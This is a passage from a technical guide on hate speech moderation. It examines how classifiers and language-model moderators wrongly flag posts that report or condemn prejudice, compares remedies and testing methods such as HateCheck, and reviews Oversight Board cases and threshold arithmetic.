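Gligorić and colleagues then rewrote the prompt for the second task. They defined use and mention and stated that a text quoting hate speech to argue against it is not hateful. They also included five worked examples, three hateful and two opposing hate. Each example contained reasoning about whether the hateful language was used or mentioned, followed by a verdict, and they instructed the model to reason step by step in the same way.

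| Prompt for GPT-4 | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.89% | 80.0% |
| With examples only | 5.02% | 79.8% |
| With definition and instruction only | 5.41% | 79.8% |
| With definition, examples and reasoning | 1.55% | 77.6% |

The two middle figures for hate caught may be misprints, because the paper also reports a relative fall of 1.49%, which would make both figures 78.8%.

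The full prompt removed more than four-fifths of the wrongful flags, but the exact figures are less certain than they look. The 1.55% appears to be the original 8.89% reduced by 82.6%, which would fit a fall from 23 errors to four. The drop in hate caught would fit a change from 67 statements to 65, so the true drop could be zero or several times larger.

If the published rates are right, a classifier given the prompt would wrongly flag 7.34 fewer of every 100 pieces of counterspeech but miss 2.39 more of every 100 hateful posts. The prompt would therefore cause more errors than it prevents once hateful posts outnumber counterspeech by more than about three to one. Counterspeech is usually much rarer than hate, and in the Reddit dataset CAD, abuse labels outnumber counterspeech labels by more than 20 to one. An operator may still think the trade worthwhile, since silencing somebody who objects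 to abuse can do more harm than leaving up one more insult among thousands.

The remedy had a larger drawback in one of the other tests. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full prompt cut wrongful flags on replies to misinformation by 73%, but the model also caught 27% less misinformation. An operator who changes models should therefore test the prompt again.

With this prompt, the model might still label a woman's post hateful when she is only reporting her boss's remark. The prompt exempts mentions that debunk hate or provide a "counternarrative", and both of its harmless examples openly denounce the prejudice, but her post does none of these things. Operators could add an example of a neutral report labelled harmless and one of an approving quotation labelled hateful, so that the model doesn't rely only on disapproval or only on signs of quotation.

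### Changing what a trained model learns

An engineer training a classifier can give reports and condemnations a class of their own. With only two classes, the harmless class lumps a woman's account of her boss's remark together with posts about buses and football. In a model with three classes, each class k has its own set of weights and its own total, z, and the scores are:

score for class k = e^(z for class k) / sum of e^z over all the classes

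If reports have their own class, a phrase like "My boss told me" can raise the total for that class. This lowers the score for expressed prejudice, even if a hostile phrase raises the total for expressed prejudice too. But the extra class won't help much if it has very few examples, as happened with counterspeech in CAD's classifier.

Another option is to run two classifiers in sequence, as Chiril and colleagues did. The second can't recover posts the first one missed, so this makes most sense when the second is too slow or expensive to run on every post.

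Contrast pairs, which keep the hostile claim and change the author's stance, reduce the classifier's reliance on words more directly. If every slur appears equally often in hateful and harmless training posts, it no longer predicts the label by itself. However, this also lowers the scores of posts whose stance the model can't recognise. In the example of 1,000 posts, a hateful post of this kind would score 0.95 before the engineer added the pairs and close to 0.5 once the pairs had balanced the data. If the threshold is 0.6, the classifier will now miss it.

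An engineer can correct for this if the ratio of hateful to harmless posts containing the hostile words is known:

corrected z = z + ln(ratio on the platform / ratio in training)

If the training data has one hateful post for every harmless one and the platform has three, the correction adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds, which raises a score of 0.5 to 0.75. Posts with clear signs of reporting or condemnation should still score low. The platform's ratio has to be estimated from a random sample of posts containing those words, because a search of posts already flagged as hate would not be reliable.

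Some engineers may want to train on functional tests, since these already contain short posts that quote and condemn hate. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned BERT on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 test posts covering 29 abilities. They repeatedly held out part of the data from training and tested the model on it.

The model improved on individual abilities and groups that it hadn't seen in training. It did not improve when the researchers left out a whole class of related abilities, such as those involving counterspeech. HateCheck's counterspeech posts all denounce hate, so training on them may not teach a model to recognise a victim's neutral report.

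Performance on two ordinary sets of tweets also got significantly worse. The model had learned accidental features of the tests, including that letters separated by spaces always meant hate. After the extra training, it rated a tweet asking for a scholarship as almost certainly hateful because the writer had put spaces between the letters. It rated a tweet insulting two people with an anti-gay slur as almost certainly harmless. Luz de Araujo and Roth did not report false positives and false negatives separately, so the effect on missed hate is unknown. An engineer who trains a classifier on a test also can no longer use that test to find out whether the classifier works.

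### Models that read a written policy

Some newer models take the rule itself as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that read a developer's policy each time they classify a text and reason about how it applies. The developer can add an exception for quotations by editing a document, with no relabelling or retraining. Here is an invented policy for the running example:

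*Flag a post if its author puts forward a hostile claim about women, or endorses somebody else's. Don't flag a post that only reports or quotes such a claim, even if the author doesn't criticise it. Quotation marks and reporting verbs are not enough to show that the author disagrees. If the author's attitude is unclear, answer "unclear".*

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on contradictory examples to teach it to follow the policy instead of memorising what is usually forbidden. If one policy bans quoted slurs and another permits them, the same post can have opposite labels, and the model can get both right only by reading the policy. The method resembles contrast pairs, but varies the policy instead of the post. They report that the model was at least as accurate as leading models about 100 times its size. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*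 (2026) describes a later small model that also accepts a custom policy, which can specify permitted content. That model can either answer at once or reason first.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives no separate results for texts that quote or condemn something. When applying several policies at once, the larger model got all of them right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models take too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content.

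### Whether they apply the exceptions

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can apply exceptions, but not dependably when a policy is long. It gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked which rules the chatbot had broken in each. Some policies contained only independent rules, while others added exceptions, which could excuse a breach, and conditions, which could make a rule stricter. The score is the percentage of conversations for which a model's list of broken rules matched the correct list, averaged over four levels of strictness.

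| Model | How it read the rules | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 |

The policies with exceptions were also longer, averaging 29 rules instead of 16, which probably explains part of the fall. The fall almost disappeared when the smaller model judged one rule at a time, along with the other parts of the policy relevant to it. An operator should therefore give such a model the hate speech rule and its exceptions instead of the platform's entire rulebook.

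GPT-5.5 also confused mention with endorsement. In one conversation, a chatbot said "some might argue" that an AI deserved credit for writing much of a paper, but added that most academic guidelines say it can't be a co-author. GPT-5.5 decided that the chatbot had broken a rule against suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author. Zhang and colleagues sampled failures in cases where the conversation clearly showed whether a rule had been broken. In 54% of them, the model made this kind of mistake, matching words without checking the rule's scope or the speaker's stance.

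The model also made the opposite error, applying an exception whose conditions had not been met, in 43% of the sampled failures on exceptions. In the paper's example, this led to a wrongful flag because the exception had its own requirements. A model that applied a quotation exception too freely would instead fail to flag hateful posts. The data were chatbot conversations, mostly about subjects other than hate, so the percentages may not carry over to social media posts.

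*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to short definitions of each kind of harm roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged, and improved F1 by up to 25%. But most of this detail concerned things like nudity and graphic images. Bluesky's human moderators handle intolerance, and their rules aren't public, so the experiment couldn't test a detailed exception for quoted hate.

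Even with the full policy, Gemini 3.5, the best model on random posts, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.58. Both recall figures are rough because fewer than 30 of the 1,000 random posts were harmful.

Models built for safety did worse. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations, including news media, universities and charities, when it used its own categories. Given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5%, while the general model it was built from flagged 2% and Gemini 3.5 flagged none. Training a model to be cautious about harmful material can evidently make it more likely to flag harmless posts.

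A plain instruction is sometimes enough to change a model's behaviour. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that its system flagged quotations, including news headlines. Telling the system not to flag quotations or indirect speech seemed to solve the problem, although only small samples were checked. But an instruction that broad would also protect prejudice quoted with approval, so it should cover only words that the poster reports without endorsing. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue more generally that written rules can't completely control what a language model does.

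*xList-Hate* uses a model to answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post. Each question is a separate request, so the model's answer about slurs is not in the input when it assesses whether the author endorses the message. A decision tree, which is a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, then combines the answers. The method usually scored below fine-tuned models on the dataset used for training, but its performance dropped less on other datasets. If condemnations are labelled as hateful in the training data, the tree can learn to ignore the answer about endorsement.

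### What each remedy costs in missed hate

| Remedy and test | Reports or condemnations wrongly flagged | Hate or sexism missed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate class for reports, Chiril and colleagues, 2020 | Under 10% of reports | 61% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, Chiril and colleagues, 2020 | Not reported | About 41%, by estimate |
| Training on contrast pairs, Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026 | None of 72 condemnations | 14 of 72 sentences using a slur (19%) |
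| Fine-tuning on HateCheck, Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022 | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| Full prompt for GPT-4, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024 | 1.55%, down from 8.89% | 22.4%, up from 20.0% |
| Gemma 4 reading Bluesky's policy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026 | Not counted separately | 33% of all harmful posts |

These tests differ too much to rank the remedies, and only the GPT-4 row compares the same model with and without a remedy. The form of guidance can also matter. When the researchers showed Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, examples of Bluesky's past decisions instead of the full policy, it missed only 8% of harmful posts, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31.

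A remedy is worth adopting only if it does better than raising the threshold for flagging posts. To test this, engineers should adjust the original and modified classifiers until both miss the same share of hate, then compare how many reports and condemnations each one flags. They should count reports and condemnations separately, because a classifier that has learned to recognise disapproval may still flag a victim's report that expresses none.

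For a large platform, the most practical design is probably to run an inexpensive trained classifier on every post, then use a model prompted with the policy to check only the flagged posts. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally. The operator should set a low threshold for flagging, since posts the classifier misses never reach the second model, and should give that model only the relevant rule and its exceptions. A low threshold sends more harmless posts to the second model, which raises computing costs and the risk that it will misclassify a victim's account of prejudice.

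## Testing for false positives on reports and criticism

Overall accuracy, like the overall false positive rate, hides mistakes on reports and condemnations because these posts are rare. Even in HateCheck, the set of test posts that Luz de Araujo and Roth used for training, only 314 of the 3,728 posts condemn someone else's hate. A classifier could flag all 314, get everything else right and still be 91.6% accurate.

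### How HateCheck works

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) borrowed the idea of functional tests from software engineering. Each test is a set of short constructed posts that checks whether a classifier can do one thing, such as tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing. They chose what to test by reading earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee said that when people quote someone to call that person out, the quotation "will get picked up by the system".

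The researchers listed 59 abilities and kept 29. They left out those that depend on context outside the post or where people disagree about the right answer, such as judging humour. Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, and the other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Most posts come from templates with a blank for the group, which the researchers filled with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

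Five trained annotators labelled each of the original 3,901 posts. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22 posts, and the kappa was 0.93. The researchers removed those 22 and every other post made from the same templates, which left 3,728. Agreement this high is rare for hate speech, and was reached partly because the researchers left out contentious posts.

Two of the tests cover posts that condemn hate. One has 173 posts that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." The other has 141 posts that refer to it more directly, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting."

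### A good score from doing nothing

Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, each trained on a different set of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. Perspective, tested in December 2020, was right on only 15.6% of the condemnations that quote hate and 18.4% of those that refer to it. SiftNinja, tested a month later, was right on 79.8% and 79.4%.

SiftNinja did much better on the two condemnation tests, but it caught only 9% of the hateful posts. A program that never flagged anything would score 100% on both condemnation tests, so SiftNinja's high score comes from flagging few posts rather than from recognizing condemnation. This table compares the combined results of the two condemnation tests with the results on hateful posts.

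| Classifier, 2020–21 | Condemnations wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 72% | 76% | 3 |
| BERT, second version | 68% | 66% | −3 |
| Perspective | 83% | 90% | 6 |
| SiftNinja | 20% | 9% | −11 |

The difference would be 100 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that flagged posts at random. None of the four classifiers scored much above 0 at separating hate from condemnation of it, and SiftNinja flagged the condemnations more than twice as often as the hate. It seems to have flagged posts mainly for containing slurs. In the test for slurs, it caught half of the hateful posts but also flagged 81% of the posts that used reclaimed slurs.

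### Seven definitions and two small models

A bachelor's thesis from Delft shows how steady the overall accuracy can stay while the treatment of condemnations changes. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, gave the HateCheck posts to LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with seven different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. Both are small open models from 2024, far behind the leading models of 2026. These are LLaMA's results:

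| Definition | What it says about quoted or condemned hate | Quoting condemnations it got right | Overall accuracy | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 3% | 84% | 3% |
| Intent-based | Offensive words alone are not enough | 5% | 84% | 4% |
| Restrictive | Criticising or rejecting hate is not hate speech | 22% | 84% | 7% |
| Based on Meta's policy | Allowed to condemn, report or discuss, if the intention is clear | 16% | 85% | 3% |
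| Based on Reddit's policy | Context matters | 34% | 86% | 6% |
| Croatian criminal law | Nothing | 11% | 84% | 2% |
| Theoretical | Nothing | 6% | 84% | 4% |

Raising the share of condemnations classified correctly from 3% to 34% means getting about 54 more posts right. This adds only 1.4 points to accuracy over 3,728 posts, so anyone who compared the definitions by accuracy would conclude that the choice hardly mattered.

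The definition that worked best for LLaMA doesn't specifically address quotations, while two that explicitly exempt condemnation did worse, so adding an exception to the prompt doesn't guarantee that a small model will apply it. Qwen did better with the restrictive definition, correctly classifying 47% of the condemnations that contained quotations, but it missed 183 hateful posts, compared with 133 under the basic definition.

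LLaMA got the same 195 of the 314 condemnations wrong under all seven definitions, and Qwen did so with 135. The prompt that helped GPT-4 in the experiment by Gligorić and colleagues included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but Dragomir used neither.

### The same test on models of 2026

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports HateCheck results from September 2026 for four models from Chinese companies. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless posts, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. MiniMax's model scored lowest, but it still classified 146 of the 173 posts that quote hate speech to condemn it correctly, compared with 27 for Perspective in 2020.

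The paper doesn't give this count for the other three models, but it reports that all four misclassified the same 26 posts. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck's definition doesn't protect, so at most two were condemnations. Good models can now classify HateCheck's condemnations correctly, though an operator still has to check the particular model it plans to use.

The same experiment found that two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than sentences that were identical except for the group named. The difference was 8.3 percentage points for Tencent's Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek's model. Hy4 classified "I have so much disdain for these women" as a personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. A miss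 rate averaged over all groups would hide this difference, so testers should calculate a separate rate for the group their classifier is meant to protect.

Comparing false positives between groups also requires using the same sentences for each group. One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless posts about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. However, HateCheck includes posts with reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these posts accounted for eight of the model's 13 errors on posts about Black people. On sentences that exist for all seven groups, its false positive rate on posts about Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups.

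### Other languages

A good result in English may not carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains similar tests in ten more languages, written by native speakers and totalling 36,582 posts. The tests adapt the English posts instead of translating them literally, and leave out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues then tested a multilingual model trained on hate speech datasets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The last column covers posts that describe people as vermin, rubbish and the like.

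| Language | Quoting condemnations it got right | Referring condemnations it got right | Dehumanising posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10% | 10% | 93% |
| Dutch | 48% | 33% | 91% |
| French | 23% | 19% | 92% |
| German | 32% | 35% | 94% |
| Hindi | 17% | 14% | 83% |
| Italian | 38% | 32% | 95% |
| Mandarin | 44% | 45% | 98% |
| Polish | 61% | 45% | 88% |
| Portuguese | 22% | 25% | 91% |
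| Spanish | 41% | 65% | 84% |

Training in a language did not reliably help the model handle condemnations in that language. It did worse in Portuguese, which it had been trained on for this task, than in Mandarin, Dutch, German or Polish, which it had not. Its macro F1 on ordinary Portuguese test data was 0.73, slightly better than earlier published results, so this weakness did not show up in the usual test.

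*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The strongest models it tested date from late 2024 and early 2025. In Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly classified between 11% and 19% of the posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and OpenAI's o3-mini between 14% and 32%. DeepSeek's model did better, with 28% to 55%, but partly because, like SiftNinja, it was less likely to flag posts as hateful in general. In Tagalog it caught only 57% of the posts expressing strong dislike of a group, while o3-mini caught 96%. Newer models have probably improved in these languages too, but English results aren't reliable evidence of that.

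### What an audit of commercial services found

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (Perspective), with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used existing datasets instead of constructed tests and concluded that the services over-moderate counterspeech.

Two of the researchers examined 928 false positives from the services and assigned reasons for the errors. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of the reasons, depending on the service. Neutral posts flagged because they named a group accounted for 6% to 27%, and descriptive statements for 9% to 35%.

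The first figure means that counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of the services' errors. The share of counterspeech that the services wrongly flag is unknown, and could be far higher or lower, because nobody counted the counterspeech they left alone. Very different services can also have the same percentage of counterspeech among their errors. It was 9% for both Google and Perspective, but on one of the two datasets that supplied the errors, Google flagged 39% of the harmless posts and Perspective flagged 1%. Perspective also missed 75% of the harmful posts in that dataset.

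### Building a test set from real posts

To measure how often a classifier wrongly flags posts that report or condemn prejudice, an operator has to start with a sample of such posts, whether or not the classifier flagged them. The operator can find them by searching for prejudiced claims and reading the replies, as they would for training data. User appeals and flagged posts are unsuitable starting points because they exclude the reports and condemnations that the classifier correctly didn't flag.

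Test sets also need to include posts that the platform has already removed. If the current classifier deletes half of the posts in which victims describe prejudice, a sample of what is still online will include only the other half, and the classifier's false positive rate will look close to zero. Outside researchers usually can't see removed posts, so the platform is in a much better position to run this test.

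People who have read the threads should label the test posts, using the same questions about source and stance as for the training data. The test set should contain no authors or threads from the training data, or the classifier may do well by recognising them. Once engineers have corrected the mistakes a test set revealed, the classifier will do better on that set than on new posts, so builders should keep a second set that the engineers never see.

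The table shows how the results might look for two invented classifiers, with 200 real posts of each kind. Classifier B is A with an added rule that exempts nearly everything in quotation marks.

| Kind of post | Error to count | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, including victims' accounts | Wrongly flagged | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| Condemnations | Wrongly flagged | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
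| Bare quotations | Flagged; the platform's policy decides whether this is an error | 60 (30%) | 6 (3%) |
| Approving quotations | Missed | 40 (20%) | 170 (85%) |
| Plain expressions of prejudice | Missed | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |

B scores better in the first two rows, but it misses most prejudice quoted with approval. A combined miss rate would largely hide this. For example, if approving quotations make up 5% of the prejudiced posts on the platform, A misses 15.3% of all prejudiced posts and B 18.5%. Builders should therefore give approving quotations a separate row.

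A table that shows only false alarms or only missed harmful posts is misleading. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), four models designed for moderation raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models did, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful posts. Majumdar and colleagues found the opposite problem on Bluesky. Nearly all their models flagged over 90% of the posts that moderators had acted on. But when the prompt included examples of past decisions, Llama 4 also flagged 49% of a random set of posts, while human annotators flagged 2.4% of the same set.

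### How certain the rates are

Classifier A flagged 10 of 200 reports, but another 200 reports would probably have given a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for small percentages:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

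Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of posts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the classifier may be wrongly flagging anywhere from one report in 37 to one in 11. Smaller tests give much wider intervals.

| Reports flagged | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
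| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

A classifier that makes no errors on 20 posts in which victims describe prejudice could still wrongly flag 16% of such posts, so an engineer who relies on this test might announce too early that the problem is solved.

The formula assumes that the posts are independent. If they come in groups, such as several from one thread, the classifier will tend to get a whole group right or wrong, and the estimate will be less precise than the number of posts suggests. A common correction divides the number of posts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of posts per group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 200 reports came from 40 threads with five posts each, and r were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 67 independent posts. The interval would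 widen to between 1.8% and 13.1%.

HateCheck's templates produced an average of more than seven posts each, so its 173 condemnations that quote hate speech may amount to only about 23 different sentences. MiniMax's error rate on these posts is 15.6%, with an uncertainty interval of 11% to 22% if the posts are treated as independent, but about 6% to 35% if the model classifies all versions of a sentence the same way.

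When two classifiers judge the same posts, testers should look at the posts on which they disagree, because the classifiers' intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be luck. A flagged 20 of the 200 condemnations (6.6% to 14.9%) and B flagged 10 (2.7% to 9.0%). Suppose B corrected 12 of A's mistakes and made two new ones. If the classifiers were equally good, each of those 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. B is therefore very probably better on condemnations, though it is worse on approving quotations.

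### What short constructed sentences cannot show

Testers can learn more from a classifier's failure on HateCheck than from its success. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that the classifier lacks a particular weakness. HateCheck's examples of condemnation all denounce hate openly, so they don't test how a classifier treats victims' neutral reports.

None of HateCheck's 18 tests for hateful content covers prejudice quoted with approval, so Classifier B's rule about quotation marks would raise its score on condemnations that quote prejudice while lowering its other HateCheck scores little or not at all. The posts also average only nine words and have no threads around them. They have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them and their correct labels.

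Longer, more colloquial posts seem to be harder to classify than templated ones. Ng and colleagues had a language model write such posts to supplement their translated templates. The F1 of o3-mini fell from 0.89 on the templates to 0.82 on the new posts in Indonesian, and from 0.83 to 0.75 in Tagalog. Some of that drop may come from flawed test posts, since only 72% of the Indonesian sample and 61% of the Tagalog sample passed every quality check.

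Classifiers have even more trouble with real posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that the best trained classifiers scored highest for hate. Some of them only quoted or mentioned hate, and precision stayed low even when the classifiers flagged only these top-scoring tweets. Raising the threshold would therefore not have stopped the classifiers from flagging tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate.

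## Limiting wrongful removals once the classifier is in use

Suppose a platform removes whatever its classifier flags, and in one day its users write 2,000 hateful posts, 6,000 posts that report or condemn prejudice, and a million ordinary posts. The table applies the error rates that Gligorić and colleagues found for GPT-4 before and after they explained use and mention in the prompt. The post counts are invented, as is the 0.1% rate at which the classifier wrongly flags ordinary posts.

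| Posts removed | Original prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, of 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,552 (77.61%) |
| Reports and condemnations, of 6,000 | 533 (8.89%) | 93 (1.55%) |
| Ordinary, of 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Share of removals that are correct | 51% | 59% |

The full prompt prevents the removal of 440 posts that report or condemn prejudice, but leaves up 48 more hateful posts. That trade is worthwhile unless the operator thinks missing a hateful post is more than nine times as bad as silencing a victim or critic. It would also stop being worthwhile if hateful posts outnumbered reports and condemnations by more than about three to one.

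Ordinary posts account for most of the mistakes, despite their tiny error rate, because there are so many of them. An engineer who only wanted to lower the total would start with posts about buses and football. But a person who loses a post about a late bus probably won't lose another for a long time, while people who write about prejudice face the higher rate each time they do it. If f is the false positive rate and errors are independent, someone who writes n posts loses at least one with probability:

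1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A woman who writes ten posts about sexism at work has a 61% chance of having at least one wrongly removed under the original prompt and a 14% chance under the full prompt. For ten ordinary posts, the chance is 1%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a classifier that misclassifies one of her posts will probably misclassify others written in the same way, so she may lose most of her posts while someone else loses none.

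### Where the process fails

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds and which can overrule the company on individual posts, has published detailed accounts of wrongful removals. The Board chooses its own cases, so these accounts are better evidence of how such mistakes happen than of how often they happen.

Sometimes wrongful removals result from a rule for posts whose author's stance is unclear. In October 2020 a Facebook user shared, without comment, a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, which claimed that arguments should appeal to emotion and that truth doesn't matter. According to the Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), Facebook treated any quotation from someone on its list of dangerous individuals as support for that person unless the post made another purpose explicit. Facebook also ignored the comments under the post, where the user's friends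 seemed to understand it as a comparison with Donald Trump's presidency. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post because the quotation didn't promote Nazi ideology, and the comments, the user's location and the timing during an election campaign all suggested political criticism. However, the Board accepted that a platform handling so many posts may sometimes have to remove one that lacks context.

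Meta made similar mistakes even when users did supply context. In December 2023 the Board overturned Meta's removal of four posts containing a different Goebbels quotation, about repeating a lie until people believe it, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024). Meta acknowledges in its *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) that all four posts included "neutral and informative descriptions" of Nazi propaganda.

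Human reviewers can also misjudge a post whose purpose is obvious. The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* concerns a picture of a belt of woven shells that an Indigenous North American artist posted in August 2021. The belt was about the unmarked graves found at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The work's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. The artist wrote that its "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

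The classifier that analysed the post was not very confident that it was hate speech. But another classifier predicted that the post would reach a large audience, so Meta's system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta couldn't explain either mistake because its moderators don't record their reasons. It restored the post after the Board selected the case, and the Board overturned the removal, calling the post a clear example of counterspeech. The Board noted that Meta, in its internal guidance, told moderators to lean towards removal when intent was unclear and gave them little help in telling hate speech from posts that quote it to condemn it. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may not have known the history, but the artist had explained it.

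In other cases the reviewer never sees the context. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a poem criticising the government and people who wouldn't protest on behalf of others, which an Instagram user posted across eight images in January 2025. Meta's automated system flagged the second image, which contained two slurs. The moderator, who could see only that image, removed it, and Meta gave the user a strike against their account. A second reviewer upheld the decision. Meta's policy staff reversed it after reading all eight images, and the Board agreed that the slurs served to condemn hostility and indifference.

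Showing reviewers the whole poem might not have been enough, because Meta's guidance defined condemnation as denouncing or challenging the slur or hateful conduct, and this poem mainly denounced a government and its apathetic voters. An annotator would have found it easier to judge the poet's stance towards gay and transgender people.

Instagram posts with several images have caused problems since then. In the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta removed an image that contained no slur. Two other images in the same post used a slur that the author was reclaiming. Meta restored the removed image after the Board asked about it.

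Wrongful removals can also result from errors in a list of banned words. In early 2025 an automated system deleted a Kenyan user's comment mocking a politician's supporters, because it contained a word that Meta had listed as an ethnic slur. A moderator rejected the appeal, but had followed the guidance correctly, so a more careful moderator would have made the same mistake. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, many Kenyans now use the word for anyone who votes without much thought, whatever their ethnicity. After questions from the Board, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment, five months after the user had posted it. The comment neither reported nor condemned prejudice, but a system that deletes every post containing a listed word would also delete posts that do.

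Two decisions from 2026 show that the problem continues. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed and then restored, only one of them in English. One was a Hindi video about a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste term also used as a slur, so masking the word would have meant masking his name. *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* concerns videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil. According to the summary in the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta should widen its exceptions and give reviewers clearer guidance about content that raises awareness.

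### Setting the threshold

The simplest control is to require a higher score before the system removes a post. How high depends on the harm of each mistake. Suppose the score p is an accurate probability that a post is hateful, a is the harm of wrongly removing a post, and b is the harm of leaving a hateful one up. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × b. Removal is therefore better when:

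p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the removal threshold is 0.5. If wrongly removing a post is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. An operator can also use two thresholds, automatically removing posts that score above 0.8 and sending those between 0.5 and 0.8 to a person for review.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for flagging posts about the conflict under several policies, including hate speech, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. Meta's systems then removed a video that appeared to show a kidnapping and another of the aftermath of a strike near a Gaza hospital. Those posts documented violence, but posts that report prejudice face the same risk. During a crisis, people have the most to report and platforms are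 most tempted to lower their thresholds.

The formula also assumes accurate scores for reports and condemnations. If a classifier gives a victim's post a score of 0.97 because it contains a slur, the post will exceed any sensible threshold and be removed.

### Sending doubtful posts to people

Flagged posts that may be reporting or condemning prejudice need a human reviewer. Checking every flagged post would be expensive, so the operator could check only those with signs of quotation or reporting, such as quotation marks, "said", "told me" or "called me". This is safer than exempting such posts from removal, because a reviewer can still remove a post that quotes prejudice with approval.

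The classifier flagged a total of 2,133 hateful posts, reports and condemnations under the original prompt. If 70% of the wrongly flagged posts and 15% of the hateful ones contain one of these cues, reviewers would check 613 posts, or 29% of the total. The results depend on how accurate the reviewers are.

| Review of posts with cues | Reports and condemnations removed | Hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|
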